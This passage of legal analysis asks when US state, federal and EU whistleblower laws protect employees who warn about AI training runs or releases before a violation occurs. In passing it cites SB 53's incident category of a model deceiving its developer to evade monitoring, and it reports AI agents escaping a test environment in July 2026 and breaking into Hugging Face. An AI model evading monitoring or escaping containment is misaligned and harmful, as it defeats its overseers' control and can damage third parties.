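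Requiring employees to state the facts behind a warning answers the objection that forecasts are hard to disprove, as long as they don't also have to investigate. According to Bishara and colleagues, Indiana requires a reasonable attempt to check that the information is correct, and Ohio requires a reasonable, good-faith effort to do so. They also describe a health physicist at General Electric whose preliminary calculations suggested that co-workers might have received enough radiation to trigger a reporting duty. The company prevented him from investigating further and dismissed him about a month after he told the Department of Energy. He lost his case because New York's statute then required an actual violation. A strict duty to check would have let the company defeat his claim by withholding the evidence. They also cite a Minnesota employee who was fired while still gathering evidence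 of securities fraud; the court held that investigating was not yet reporting. Employees should therefore have to state only the facts they already have, since their employer may control the rest.

Kansas and Colorado laws for public employees withdraw protection from anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses false information. This rule is easier to apply to an invented order or a forged draft than to a forecast, which can turn out wrong without anyone having lied. Deliberate falsehood also seems to be rare, so withdrawing protection from liars is fair but will not reduce false alarms much. Spagnolo, Buccirossi and Immordino, in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, write that fraudulent reports have not been a major problem for several US reward programmes, even though those programmes offer money. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *False Narratives Around False Whistleblower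 Reporting* counts only five people whom the SEC has barred for repeated inaccurate filings, though the firm represents whistleblowers and the count excludes honest mistakes.

Protecting only early warnings that state facts would probably do the most good for the least harm. This rule would protect the valve engineer if she wrote on Tuesday, "He told me this morning that the failed tests are not going in Friday's report," but not a colleague who wrote only that he had a bad feeling about Friday.

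## Can a warning before an AI model is trained or released count as a report of a violation?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which came into force on 1 January 2026, applies to companies that train the largest AI models. It requires them to publish information about their models and report serious incidents to the state, but it does not ban any particular model. The biggest companies must also write and follow a safety framework.

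An employee may learn in March that a training run planned for April will violate her company's framework, or that a model due for release on Monday has no transparency report. SB 53's whistleblower section covers reports that a company "has violated" the act, so whether it protects her depends on when the company would first breach the duty in question.

### When a company can first break each duty

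A frontier developer is a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, or has begun a training run in which it intends to use that many. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The table is based on the text of the act in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

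| Duty | Who owes it | Earliest breach |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Large frontier developers | The first day the company is large and has not published one |
| Follow the framework | Large frontier developers | As soon as the company departs from it, even before training |
| Publish any material change to the framework, with reasons | Large frontier developers | When 30 days have passed since the change |
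| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers | The release of a new or substantially modified model |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments of internal use | Large frontier developers | The first missed date, normally every three months |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
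| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | When the company makes the statement |
| Make no such statement about following the framework | Large frontier developers | When the company makes the statement |

A company can therefore break several of these duties long before release. Even the duty to report incidents can apply during training. Most critical safety incidents involve actual harm, but one kind requires only that a model deceive its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company that discovers this on 1 May breaks the law if it has not told California's Office of Emergency Services by the end of 16 May, whether or not it ever releases the model.

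Under SB 53, only large frontier developers can be fined, up to $1 million per violation. A smaller frontier developer that releases a model without a transparency report faces no fine, but it has still violated the act, so an employee can report the violation.

### How a company's promise becomes a legal duty

The duty to follow the framework is unusual because the company writes most of the framework itself. Suppose a large frontier developer includes this commitment in its published framework: "We will not start a training run above 10^26 operations until an outside firm has tested our security." SB 53 does not require that promise, but once the developer has made it, starting such a run without the test breaks state law. A competitor that promised nothing about training could lawfully start an identical run.

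The same warning can therefore be a report of a legal violation at one company and a complaint about bad practice at another. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the California, New York and Illinois laws, defends mandatory transparency partly because it holds developers to their safety commitments. That is an advantage, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, for example by committing only to "consider security before training", which is hard to violate.

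SB 53 limits this problem by listing ten topics that every framework must cover. None of them is the decision to start training. The closest are the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the review of risk assessments before a company releases a model or uses it extensively itself. A company must describe its approach to these topics, but the act does not specify how precisely. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists the amount of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. If the state requires more detail, more early warnings will concern something the company is legally bound to do.

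A company can also change its promise. It then has 30 days to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change, so the public may learn of the change only after the company has acted on it.

### The words "has violated"

SB 53 put its whistleblower rules in the Labor Code. Section 1107.1(a), as it appears in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a "covered employee" for certain disclosures. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Under paragraph (2), she must have reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses that the developer "has violated" the act's transparency rules. (Paragraph (1) separately protects reports of danger from a catastrophic risk.)

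"Has violated" excludes a planned violation much more clearly than Michigan's "a violation" does, because a violation can be in the future, but a company has not yet violated a duty that falls due next month. The Florida Supreme Court's reading of "is" in *Gessner* does not help an employee who warns of a planned violation either, because "has violated" refers to something the company did, not to a kind of conduct.

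A court would probably hold that paragraph (2) does not cover a breach that is only planned. An employee's lawyer could point out that the act requires courts to interpret it liberally, and that legislators described whistleblower protections as a key way to increase transparency. But a liberal interpretation requires some ambiguity, and paragraph (2) has very little. The drafters also addressed the future in the neighbouring paragraph on danger, which makes it harder to argue that they simply overlooked it in paragraph (2).

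The words "reasonable cause to believe" do not change this. They protect an employee who reports, after a release, that the company published no transparency report, even if it had put one on a page she missed. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that this standard encourages employees to come forward before their concerns turn into concrete harm. That is true where the violation comes before the harm, as when a company lies about its safeguards months before an accident, but the standard doesn't help an employee who speaks before the violation.

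The anonymous reporting channel that large frontier developers must provide has the same limit. It has to accept good-faith disclosures that the company "violated" the act or that its activities present a catastrophic danger. A company may choose to accept warnings about violations that have not yet happened, but SB 53 does not require it to. The company has to update the employee only monthly and share disclosures with its directors only quarterly, so a warning given a week before release could reach the board after the model is public.

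The Institute for Law & AI also notes that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. An employee who used the channel properly may therefore have no claim under section 1107.1 if someone works out who she is and retaliates.

### The general rule for California employees

Section 1102.5(b) of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower rule, protects employees of any company who report information that they have reasonable cause to believe discloses "a violation" of a state or federal statute, including SB 53. The wording does not specify whether the violation must already have happened.

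The narrower wording in SB 53 does not override section 1102.5, even though courts often prefer a specific rule to a general one when the two conflict. Section 1107.1(j) provides that the new section does not "impair or limit" section 1102.5, including the right of employees who are not covered to report violations of the act. It also makes the remedies cumulative, so a covered employee can use both sections.

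The general rule is especially important for early warnings because the first people to hear of a plan often don't work on a safety team. An engineer who schedules computing time may know when a training run will start before the people who assess its risks do. The Institute for Law & AI points out that even employees who carry out SB 53's other duties, such as preparing a transparency report, are not clearly covered employees.

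Section 1102.5(b) also protects disclosures to any government agency. The recipients listed in section 1107.1(a) include the Attorney General and federal authorities but not the Office of Emergency Services, the state body that receives incident reports. An employee who writes to that office would need to rely on section 1102.5(b).

No California appellate decision appears to have settled whether section 1102.5(b) covers a violation that has not yet begun. *Green* concerns how certain the employee must be and does not address when the violation happens. In the Ninth Circuit's *Killgore*, the disputed work was already under way. Even the Institute for Law & AI, which wants broad protection, describes the rule as covering a belief that a violation "occurred".

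Employers have a reasonable argument based on the next subsection, 1102.5(c), which protects refusals to take part in an activity that "would result in" a violation. Subsection (b) does not use "would", so perhaps legislators meant it to cover only existing violations. But a rule about refusals has to cover violations that have not happened yet, so the difference in wording is weak evidence of which reports legislators meant to protect.

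The Ninth Circuit was concerned that employers could fire a whistleblower first and break the law afterwards, and that concern applies equally to a planned violation. A California court that shared it would probably protect an employee who reported a firm decision to break SB 53. But in *Pace*, Michigan's highest court held that almost the same words don't cover reports of planned violations, so an employee can't count on that protection.

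### A month before training

Suppose a safety researcher works for a large frontier developer whose framework contains the promise about outside security testing. On 1 March she learns that the head of training has decided to start a new run on 1 April, although the testing firm cannot come until May. She emails the research director to say that the run will violate the framework. The company fires her a week later.

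She probably has no claim under section 1107.1(a)(2), because the company can still keep its promise on 1 March by delaying the run. She has a better argument under section 1102.5(b). The date and the promise are definite, and the person in charge has already decided to go ahead, so the plan is much more than the "mere thought, suggestion, or discussion" that Judge Lourie excluded in *Reid*.

The company could answer that it was planning to change the framework. If it dropped the promise on 31 March, it would have until 30 April to publish the change, when the run would already be four weeks old. The act does not make clear which version the company must follow in those four weeks. The company would argue for the new one, since the act defines a framework as "documented" protocols and an internal document meets that definition. The employee would argue that the company must follow the framework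 it publishes. Her reading seems better, because a public promise means very little if the company can cancel it in private. Either way, the company risks misleading people if it leaves the old promise on its website while breaking it.

A company might also argue that its framework does not yet apply. SB 53 requires a framework for the company's "frontier models", and defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" using more than 10^26 operations. If the April run will use 3 × 10^26 operations, spread evenly over 90 days, the company could argue that the model will not be a frontier model until day 30. This argument is weak because the act also refers to someone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which would make no sense if a model could not be a frontier model on its first day of training.

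The researcher would be safer if she could identify something the company has already done wrong, and the wording of the company's promise may help her do so. If the framework requires the security test at least 60 days before training, the company missed that deadline on 31 January, so she is reporting a completed violation in her email on 1 March. If the framework doesn't specify the 60 days, she is reporting only a plan.

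Public statements may help too. Suppose that on 25 February, after the head of training made the decision, the company told customers that it "tests security before every major run" and was following its framework. An employee could reasonably believe this statement was already misleading. SB 53 exempts statements that are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances, and the company might claim that the press office didn't know about the decision. That excuse would be much weaker if the company repeated the statement on 10 March, after her warning, because someone in charge would then know why it was wrong.

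It is less clear whether the framework itself becomes a false statement once the company secretly decides not to follow it. The company may have meant the promise when it published it, and the act forbids a company to "make" a misleading statement but does not forbid leaving one uncorrected. An employee could argue that the company makes the statement again each time someone visits the page. No court seems to have considered this argument under SB 53.

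### A week before release

Suppose a company plans to release a model next Monday, and a product manager tells her supervisor that nobody has written the transparency report. The company has to publish the report "before, or concurrently with" the release, so it has not yet broken that duty when she gives the warning. Section 1107.1(a)(2) would therefore not protect her, even if she were a covered employee.

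Under section 1102.5(b), she would first have to persuade the court that the rule covers future violations. She would then need a good reason to expect one. The size of the company matters here. A smaller frontier developer has to publish only seven items:

- its website
- a way to contact it
- the release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
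- any general restrictions on using it

Somebody could write that in an afternoon, so if it is missing a week before release, most likely nobody has got round to it yet.

A large frontier developer must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. If nobody has done the assessments, the company can't truthfully summarise them by Monday. It can publish a false or incomplete summary, or delay the release. The product manager then has much better grounds for expecting a violation, especially if her supervisor has told her that the release date won't change.

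The company may already have broken a different duty. Its framework has to describe how it reviews risk assessments as part of its decision to release a model. Suppose the company promises in its framework that a safety committee will review them before that decision, but the chief executive approved the release last Friday without the committee. The company then broke its framework on Friday, and an employee who reports "we approved this release without the review" is describing a completed violation. If she reports only "we have no transparency report", she is warning of a violation that would occur when the model is released on Monday.

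She should also check whether anyone outside the company has the model. Under SB 53, a model is deployed once a third party can use it, unless the main purpose of giving access is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving it to an outside laboratory to test for dangerous abilities is therefore not deployment. If twenty customers have been using an early version in their own products, the model has probably been deployed, whatever the company calls the arrangement. If so, the report was due when the first customer got access.

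### Before the company is a frontier developer

The third employee works for a start-up whose largest model took 4 × 10^25 operations to train. The start-up plans to begin a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations in June. In March, she warns the chief executive that the company has no process for reporting incidents and will break SB 53 once the run begins.

Section 1107.1 does not protect her in March, whether she reports a violation or warns of catastrophic danger, because it applies only to frontier developers and her employer is not one yet. If the company fires her in May, the section will still not apply to it, and starting the run in June would probably not extend the section to the earlier firing.

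Section 1102.5(b) applies because it covers every employer, but her forecast comes true only if the company starts the run and then breaks a duty. If she thinks the first is 80% likely and the second is 60% likely once the run has begun, the chance of a violation is 48% (0.8 × 0.6). The company also has three months to set up a process, and it must report an incident only if one occurs. A court could easily call her forecast a "chain of speculation", the phrase the majority used in *Livingston*.

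She may also be wrong about what the law will require. If the start-up and its affiliates took in less than $500 million in revenue last year, it will not be a large frontier developer even after the June run, so it will not have to publish or follow a safety framework. A warning that it is about to train a huge model without one may be sensible, but doing so would not violate SB 53.

Under the act, a company becomes a frontier developer once it has begun training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations, so the start-up would qualify on the first day of the run. Later training counts toward the total. If a company trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then used another 2 × 10^25 to refine it, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, and the model would pass the threshold halfway through the refinement.

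Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has reached this point. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to be frontier developers, and only OpenAI as publicly known to be a large frontier developer. An employee who knows the size of a training run may therefore know better than a regulator whether SB 53 applies, but she will lose the protection of section 1107.1 if she speaks before the run starts.

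### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed laws with nearly the same definitions and duties as SB 53, but neither takes effect until 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed the final version of its law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's governor signed its law on 6 July, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). KPMG added that it was unclear whether a December 2025 federal executive order would lead to challenges to the three state laws.

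Both new laws create a duty that a company can break before it releases a model. Under section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and section 18 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts. If a large developer is already training a model in Illinois on 2 January 2027 without having filed one, an employee who points this out is reporting an existing violation, even if release is a year away. But the statement has little to do with safety, so a missing one will rarely be what worries an employee.

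The framework duty starts later in Illinois, on 1 January 2028, so a company that breaks its own framework during 2027 will violate California and New York law but not Illinois law. The Illinois act applies the 2028 date only to the framework and to annual outside audits, so its other duties, including transparency reports and incident reports, appear to start in 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) can be read as giving the 2028 date for those reports too.

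The audits could make broken promises easier to prove. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards, and that New York dropped a similar requirement during negotiations. But an audit covers what a company has already done, so an employee who warns about next month's training run will usually do so before any auditor has reviewed it.

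Illinois copied California's whistleblower wording, including "has violated", but improved the list of places an employee can report to by adding the state agency that administers the act. Davis Wright Tremaine also presents the anonymous internal channel with monthly updates as an advance on California's SB 53, but SB 53 already requires one.

Illinois made a more significant change to its general Whistleblower Act. New subsection 15(e) protects employees who in good faith disclose "any violation" of the AI law, or threaten to do so. It doesn't use the word "has", list approved recipients or explicitly require the employee's belief to be reasonable. It leaves the same gap on timing as Michigan's statute. The older subsections protect employees with a "good faith belief" that a practice violates the law, but 15(e) refers to disclosing a violation, so an employer could argue that there must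 actually be one. An employee who makes an honest mistake would therefore do better to rely on the older subsections as well.

New York's RAISE Act contains no whistleblower section. Davis Wright Tremaine says the state has no such provisions at all, which is true of the AI law but could mislead employees. New York's general whistleblower law, in the text published by the New York State Senate, already protects an employee who tells a supervisor or public body about a practice that she reasonably believes "is in violation of law", and it will cover breaches of the RAISE Act. The Florida majority read "is in violation" to include conduct that has not yet happened. New York courts need not follow that reading, but the phrase gives an employee who reports a planned breach a better textual argument for protection in New York than in California, where the wording is "has violated".

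New York's general law also covers contractors, according to the Institute for Law & AI, while California's does not. AI companies often hire contractors to test models before release, and those contractors may be the first to notice that a promised test has not taken place.

### The EU AI Act

EU law sets an earlier deadline for telling the authorities about a large model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if it exceeds a computing threshold of 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes.

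Article 52 requires the company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of it becoming known that it will. The recitals explain that training takes a lot of planning, including reserving computing power, so a company can know before training is complete that its model will meet the threshold. Suppose the start-up approves its June run on 1 March, with a budget of 2 × 10^26 operations, twenty times the EU threshold, and plans to sell the model in Europe. If approval means that the company knows the model will meet the threshold, the notification is due by 15 March. If the company has not sent it by then, an employee could report a completed violation on 16 March, two and a half months before training begins.

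The company could argue that an approved budget is only a plan, and that it will not know whether the run will pass the threshold until training is going well. This argument would be more convincing for a run expected to use 1.1 × 10^25 operations than for one that would pass the threshold in its first few days.

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The Directive covers breaches that are "very likely to occur", so an employee in Europe does not always have to wait for the deadline to pass before reporting. If the chief executive has told her by 10 March that the company will not notify anyone, she already has good grounds to say a breach is very likely.

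Under the act's original timetable, the rules for general-purpose models, including the duty to notify, applied from 2 August 2025, but the whistleblower protection in Article 87 applied only from 2 August 2026. In the year between, an employee who reported a missing notification was protected only if her country's whistleblower law covered her for some other reason. Even now her position may depend on national law. The AI Act is a regulation and applies directly, but for whistleblower protection it refers to a directive, which countries have to write into their own laws. If a country's law lists the EU rules it covers and does not yet include the AI Act, a court will have to decide how far Article 87 protects her on its own.

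If an American company sells models in Europe, the AI Act binds it, but its employees in San Francisco probably cannot use these rules against it. Employees in its Dublin office may be able to.

### The three warnings under each law

The table shows how these laws apply to the three warnings above, assuming that the company operates in each place, that each employee works under the law in question and that she warns someone the law allows her to tell. The New York and Illinois columns show the law from 1 January 2027.

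| Warning | California, section 1107.1(a)(2) | California, section 1102.5(b) | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month before training: the run will break the framework | No, unless the company has already missed a step or misled someone | Arguable | Arguable | No in 2027, because the framework duty has not begun; arguable from 2028 | Only if the run would very likely break an AI Act duty too, such as the one on cybersecurity |
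| A week before release: no transparency report exists | No, unless the release decision broke the framework or customers already have the model | Arguable, and stronger at a large developer | Arguable, and stronger at a large developer | Arguable, and stronger at a large developer | Yes, if documents that the AI Act requires at release will very likely be missing |
| Before the company is a frontier developer: it will break the law after the run starts | No | Weak | Weak | Weak | Yes for the missing notification, once a breach has happened or is very likely |

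The start-up's employee has the weakest case of the three in the United States because the state laws impose no duties on her company until training starts. In Europe she has the clearest case, if she complains about the missing notification rather than the incident process.

For the first two employees, what the warning says may matter as much as when they give it. If the safety researcher writes only "this run will break our framework", she needs a court to accept that the law covers planned violations. If she can also write "we told customers last week that we test before every run, and we had already decided not to", she is reporting something that has already happened, and the words "has violated" are no longer an obstacle.

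## Can a warning be protected as a report of danger when no violation can be named?

An AI company can build a dangerous model without breaking any law, since SB 53 and similar statutes mostly regulate what companies publish, report and promise. An employee worried about the model itself may never have a violation to report. A provision that protects reports of danger may still cover her, because it does not require a violation.

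Danger provisions also seem to avoid the problem of timing, because a danger exists before any harm occurs. A bridge with a cracked support is dangerous today even if it stands for another year, so an inspector who reports the crack is describing the bridge's present condition.

Suppose the valve firm has already sold some of the valves that failed their tests. The engineer can report that danger on Monday, before her manager has decided anything about Friday's report. But if the faulty valves are still in the warehouse, they endanger the public only if the firm ships them, and the firm can say she is guessing that it will. So timing still matters, although judges treat it as a question of degree.

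### How likely, how soon and how serious

The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" as well as reports of violations. The leading case on that phrase concerns Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police. In November 2003 she told a *Washington Post* reporter that her force had too few officers. She said accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, where two officers often patrolled instead of the recommended four. Her supervisor put her on leave three days after the article appeared, and the Interior Department dismissed her the following July.

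The Merit Systems Protection Board treated her remarks as a disagreement about policy, which it would protect only if reasonable people could not debate the policy. In the Federal Circuit's *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), Judge Prost held that this test applies to reports of gross mismanagement, not to reports of danger. A policy that reasonable people defend can still put the public at risk. Prost named three factors that help show whether a danger is substantial and specific:

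- How likely the harm is. A danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" does not qualify.
- How soon it may come. Harm in the near future counts for much more than harm in the distant future.
- How serious the consequences would be.

The first two factors bear on whether the danger is specific, and the third on whether it is substantial.

This test is more flexible than the one in *Reid*, a contract case the same court had decided three months earlier, which requires a violation to be imminent. A distant danger has a weaker claim to protection, but Prost set no cut-off date. She repeated an earlier holding that the Act does not protect the disclosure of a danger "only potentially arising in the future". That holding makes more sense as a rule against speculation, under which the danger must exist now even if the harm comes later, because a literal reading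 would exclude many useful warnings.

"Likely" also can't mean more probable than not here. Prost quoted a 1978 Senate report that gave two examples. The law would not protect a general complaint that the Environmental Protection Agency does too little for the environment, but it would protect a nuclear engineer who alleged that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate. A reactor with poor cooling may run for a long time without an accident. If the chance of an accident were 2% a year, the reactor would have about a 55% chance of running for thirty years without one (0.98^30 ≈ 0.55). The senators plainly did not expect the engineer to wait until an accident was more likely than not before giving a warning.

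The law is unsettled on how far a danger's seriousness can make up for its low probability. The Act requires a danger to be both substantial and specific, so a judge could accept that a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster is substantial and still find it too speculative. The reactor example suggests that identifying a particular defect helps, because the engineer can then explain how the accident would happen.

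Chambers returned to the Federal Circuit two years later. In *Chambers v. Department of Interior* (2010), Judge Dyk held that the Act protected her statement about the parkway because it identified both a cause (two officers instead of four) and a consequence (more accidents). He held that it did not protect her disclosure that she had asked for $8 million more in funding, because the figure by itself revealed no danger. The court sent the case back to the Board to decide whether the other charges were enough to uphold her dismissal.

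Timing was an easy question for the parkway statement, because accidents had already increased. Dyk mentioned two earlier cases that are closer to pure warnings. In one, an employee of an agency that transports nuclear weapons objected to handing safety management to people without the right training. The Federal Circuit let her claim go ahead even though the change had only been proposed. In the other, a designer of army body armour complained that real mines were much more powerful than the ones he had been asked to design for. The Board held that his complaint was protected and that, because he was objecting to the design requirements, he did not have to wait until a soldier was hurt.

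### More than 50 people in a single incident

SB 53 protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that a frontier developer's activities "pose a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. This provision is separate from the one on reporting that a company "has violated" the act.

The definition in the California Labor Code's *California § 1107* (2025) makes this much narrower than the federal rule. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the company's development, storage, use or deployment of a foundation model will materially contribute to one of two results. The first is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the second is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a model does at least one of the following:

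- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The threshold concerns the size of the harm, and the definition sets no minimum probability beyond "foreseeable and material", so a risk with fewer expected deaths might qualify when one with more does not. A 90% chance of an accident that would kill 40 people means 36 expected deaths, but it is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53. A 1% chance of an accident that would kill 3,000 people means 30 expected deaths, and it might qualify. An employee who reported the second risk would still have to argue that a 1% chance is a "specific and substantial" danger. California courts need not follow *Chambers*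 on what those words mean, but an employer would cite it.

The Institute for Law & AI criticises the definition because employees can seldom calculate how much harm a new kind of risk might do. It also points out that the definition excludes hundreds of deaths that happen at different times and in different ways, as well as a cyberattack of any scale that a person directed the model to carry out. Companies must report critical safety incidents after they happen, but an employee who warns that one may happen gets no separate protection for the warning.

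Only covered employees can use SB 53's danger provision. California's general whistleblower rule doesn't help other employees, because it protects only reports of violations.

A protected report of danger may also achieve little. A covered employee can report a danger to the Attorney General, but the institute says the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law.

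### Can an untrained model pose a danger?

Suppose a frontier developer plans to start training a model next month, and a covered employee warns that the model will be able to help people make biological weapons. The company could answer that a model that does not exist can't help anyone, so the company's activities do not yet "pose" a danger.

She has a good reply based on the definition's wording, which requires the danger to come from the developer's activities, not from a finished model, and includes "development" among those activities. Development can reasonably include work done before training, such as choosing the data and deciding which safeguards to build. The definition also covers a risk that this work "will" contribute to harm, so neither the harm nor the model that causes it has to exist yet. The armour designer's case also supports her, because he complained about what the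 Army wanted the armour to withstand.

If the company is still only discussing whether to train the model, her argument is much weaker, because it is hard to call a discussion an activity that poses a danger.

Her bigger difficulty is evidence, because nobody can test a model before training it. A warning that larger models are more dangerous is the sort of general criticism the senators wanted to exclude. Her case would be much stronger if the company's previous model had nearly reached the company's own threshold for danger, and the new one would use ten times the computing power and the same biological data.

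Even then, the company could describe a chain of events like the one that defeated Mark Livingston's claim. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model will have the dangerous ability, a 50% chance that the company will then release it without adequate safeguards, and a 10% chance that somebody will use it in an attack that injures more than 50 people. The chance of all three is 4.5% (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1). At those odds, Livingston's fear of fraud would have failed almost any test. But a 4.5% chance of a biological attack is surely a material risk, and most people would call it a substantial danger. An employee who can explain each step ought to be protected, although no court seems to have decided whether SB 53 protects her.

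### New York's lower threshold

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, also covers an employer's practices that an employee reasonably believes pose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the law covers significant harm to even one person. The law's protection is not limited to safety staff.

Suppose a company is about to release a medical chatbot that sometimes recommends a fatal dose of a common drug. An employee in New York who reports this has a strong claim. California's SB 53 would not cover the same report, even if the chatbot might kill hundreds of people, because each death would be a separate incident and bad medical advice is not one of the kinds of behaviour the law lists.

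Timing is still a problem under New York law, because the release is a week away and the company could say that an unreleased chatbot endangers nobody. But a release date and a test result showing the fatal dose would make the danger near and specific, as the *Chambers* factors require. New York judges don't have to use those factors, though the similar wording makes them an obvious guide.

### The proposals in Congress

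In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter about their right to warn the public. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Members of Congress have since made three proposals to protect AI employees, two of which would cover reports of danger.

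U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in May 2025. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report an "AI violation" to a federal authority, a member of Congress or a suitable person at the company. An AI violation is either a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that developing, deploying or using AI "may pose" to public safety, public health or national security.

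The bill's "may pose" is more forward-looking than the "pose" in SB 53, so an employee could argue that it covers a model still in planning, since developing the model may pose a danger later. But the danger must still be substantial and specific, and federal judges would probably use *Chambers* to decide what that means. The bill also protects reports of conduct that the employee reasonably believes "constitutes" an AI violation. The *Livingston* majority read that verb as excluding planned violations, so someone who warns of a coming breach of federal law could face the same argument.

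The words "failure to appropriately respond" could also make protection depend on when an employee gives a warning. If she tells her manager about a danger on the day she discovers it, the company has not yet had a chance to respond, so it may not have failed to do so. The bill might not cover that warning, but it would cover a second one made after the manager ignored the first. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (2026) wants Congress to delete the phrase because it adds an undefined extra test. Deleting it would improve the bill, since the first warning leaves the most time to act.

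S. 1792 separately protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire advanced AI technology by theft or other means. Hardly any whistleblower law sets a lower standard of likelihood. The employee doesn't need to show that a theft is probable or that the public is in danger.

The bill went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Representative Jay Obernolte leads the House version, H.R. 3460, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips.

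In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment added protection for contractors, but S. 1792 already covered them.

Williams (2026) reports in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* that the House approved its version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212. In mid-October, only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's version, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. A month later, Tiahrt (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*. Even if Congress passes the bill, the amendment will become law only if the two chambers include it in the final text.

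The third proposal is the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte wrote with Representative Lori Trahan. They published a draft on 4 June 2026 to collect comments before introducing it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The act would create federal duties much like those in SB 53. Its whistleblower section covers employees and contractors who report "a violation of federal AI law" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*).

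The draft has no danger provision, although Obernolte's other bill has one. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the lack of effective whistleblower protection a serious defect, because legal AI development could still threaten public safety. He adds that Trahan's office has signalled it may be willing to fix this.

The draft could also remove protection. For three years it would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Bullock writes that there is no consensus on which laws these are, but SB 53 is an obvious candidate. If the draft overrode SB 53's whistleblower section, covered employees in California would lose their right to report catastrophic dangers and gain only a right to report violations. California could argue that a rule about firing people does not regulate the development of models. New York's section 740 should survive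 because the draft exempts laws of general application.

### A warning before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for cybersecurity skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sayidali and colleagues ask whether the law would have protected an employee who warned the government of the risk beforehand.

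If she had warned a week before the evaluation, she would have had difficulty naming a law that OpenAI was about to break. The main federal law on computer crime punishes intentional break-ins, and a company that fails to contain its agents does not intend a break-in. Unless OpenAI had made a binding promise about how it isolates such tests, she could have reported only a danger.

How much she said would matter a great deal, as two invented messages show. In the first she writes only, "The test environment may not hold." In the second she writes that an agent got through the same gateway in a trial last month, that the new agents are much better at breaking into computers, that hospitals rely on the software the agents will practise on, and that her manager has refused to delay Friday's run.

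| Law | "The test environment may not hold" | The detailed warning |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Whistleblower Protection Act, if she worked for a government agency | Probably not | Probably yes |
| California, SB 53's danger provision | No | Arguable, if she is a covered employee and can explain how more than 50 people might be seriously hurt |
| New York, section 740 | Doubtful | Probably yes |
| S. 1792 or the Grassley-Coons amendment, if enacted | Doubtful as a danger; possible as a security vulnerability | Yes |
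| Great American AI Act draft, if enacted | No | No, unless the run would also violate federal AI law |

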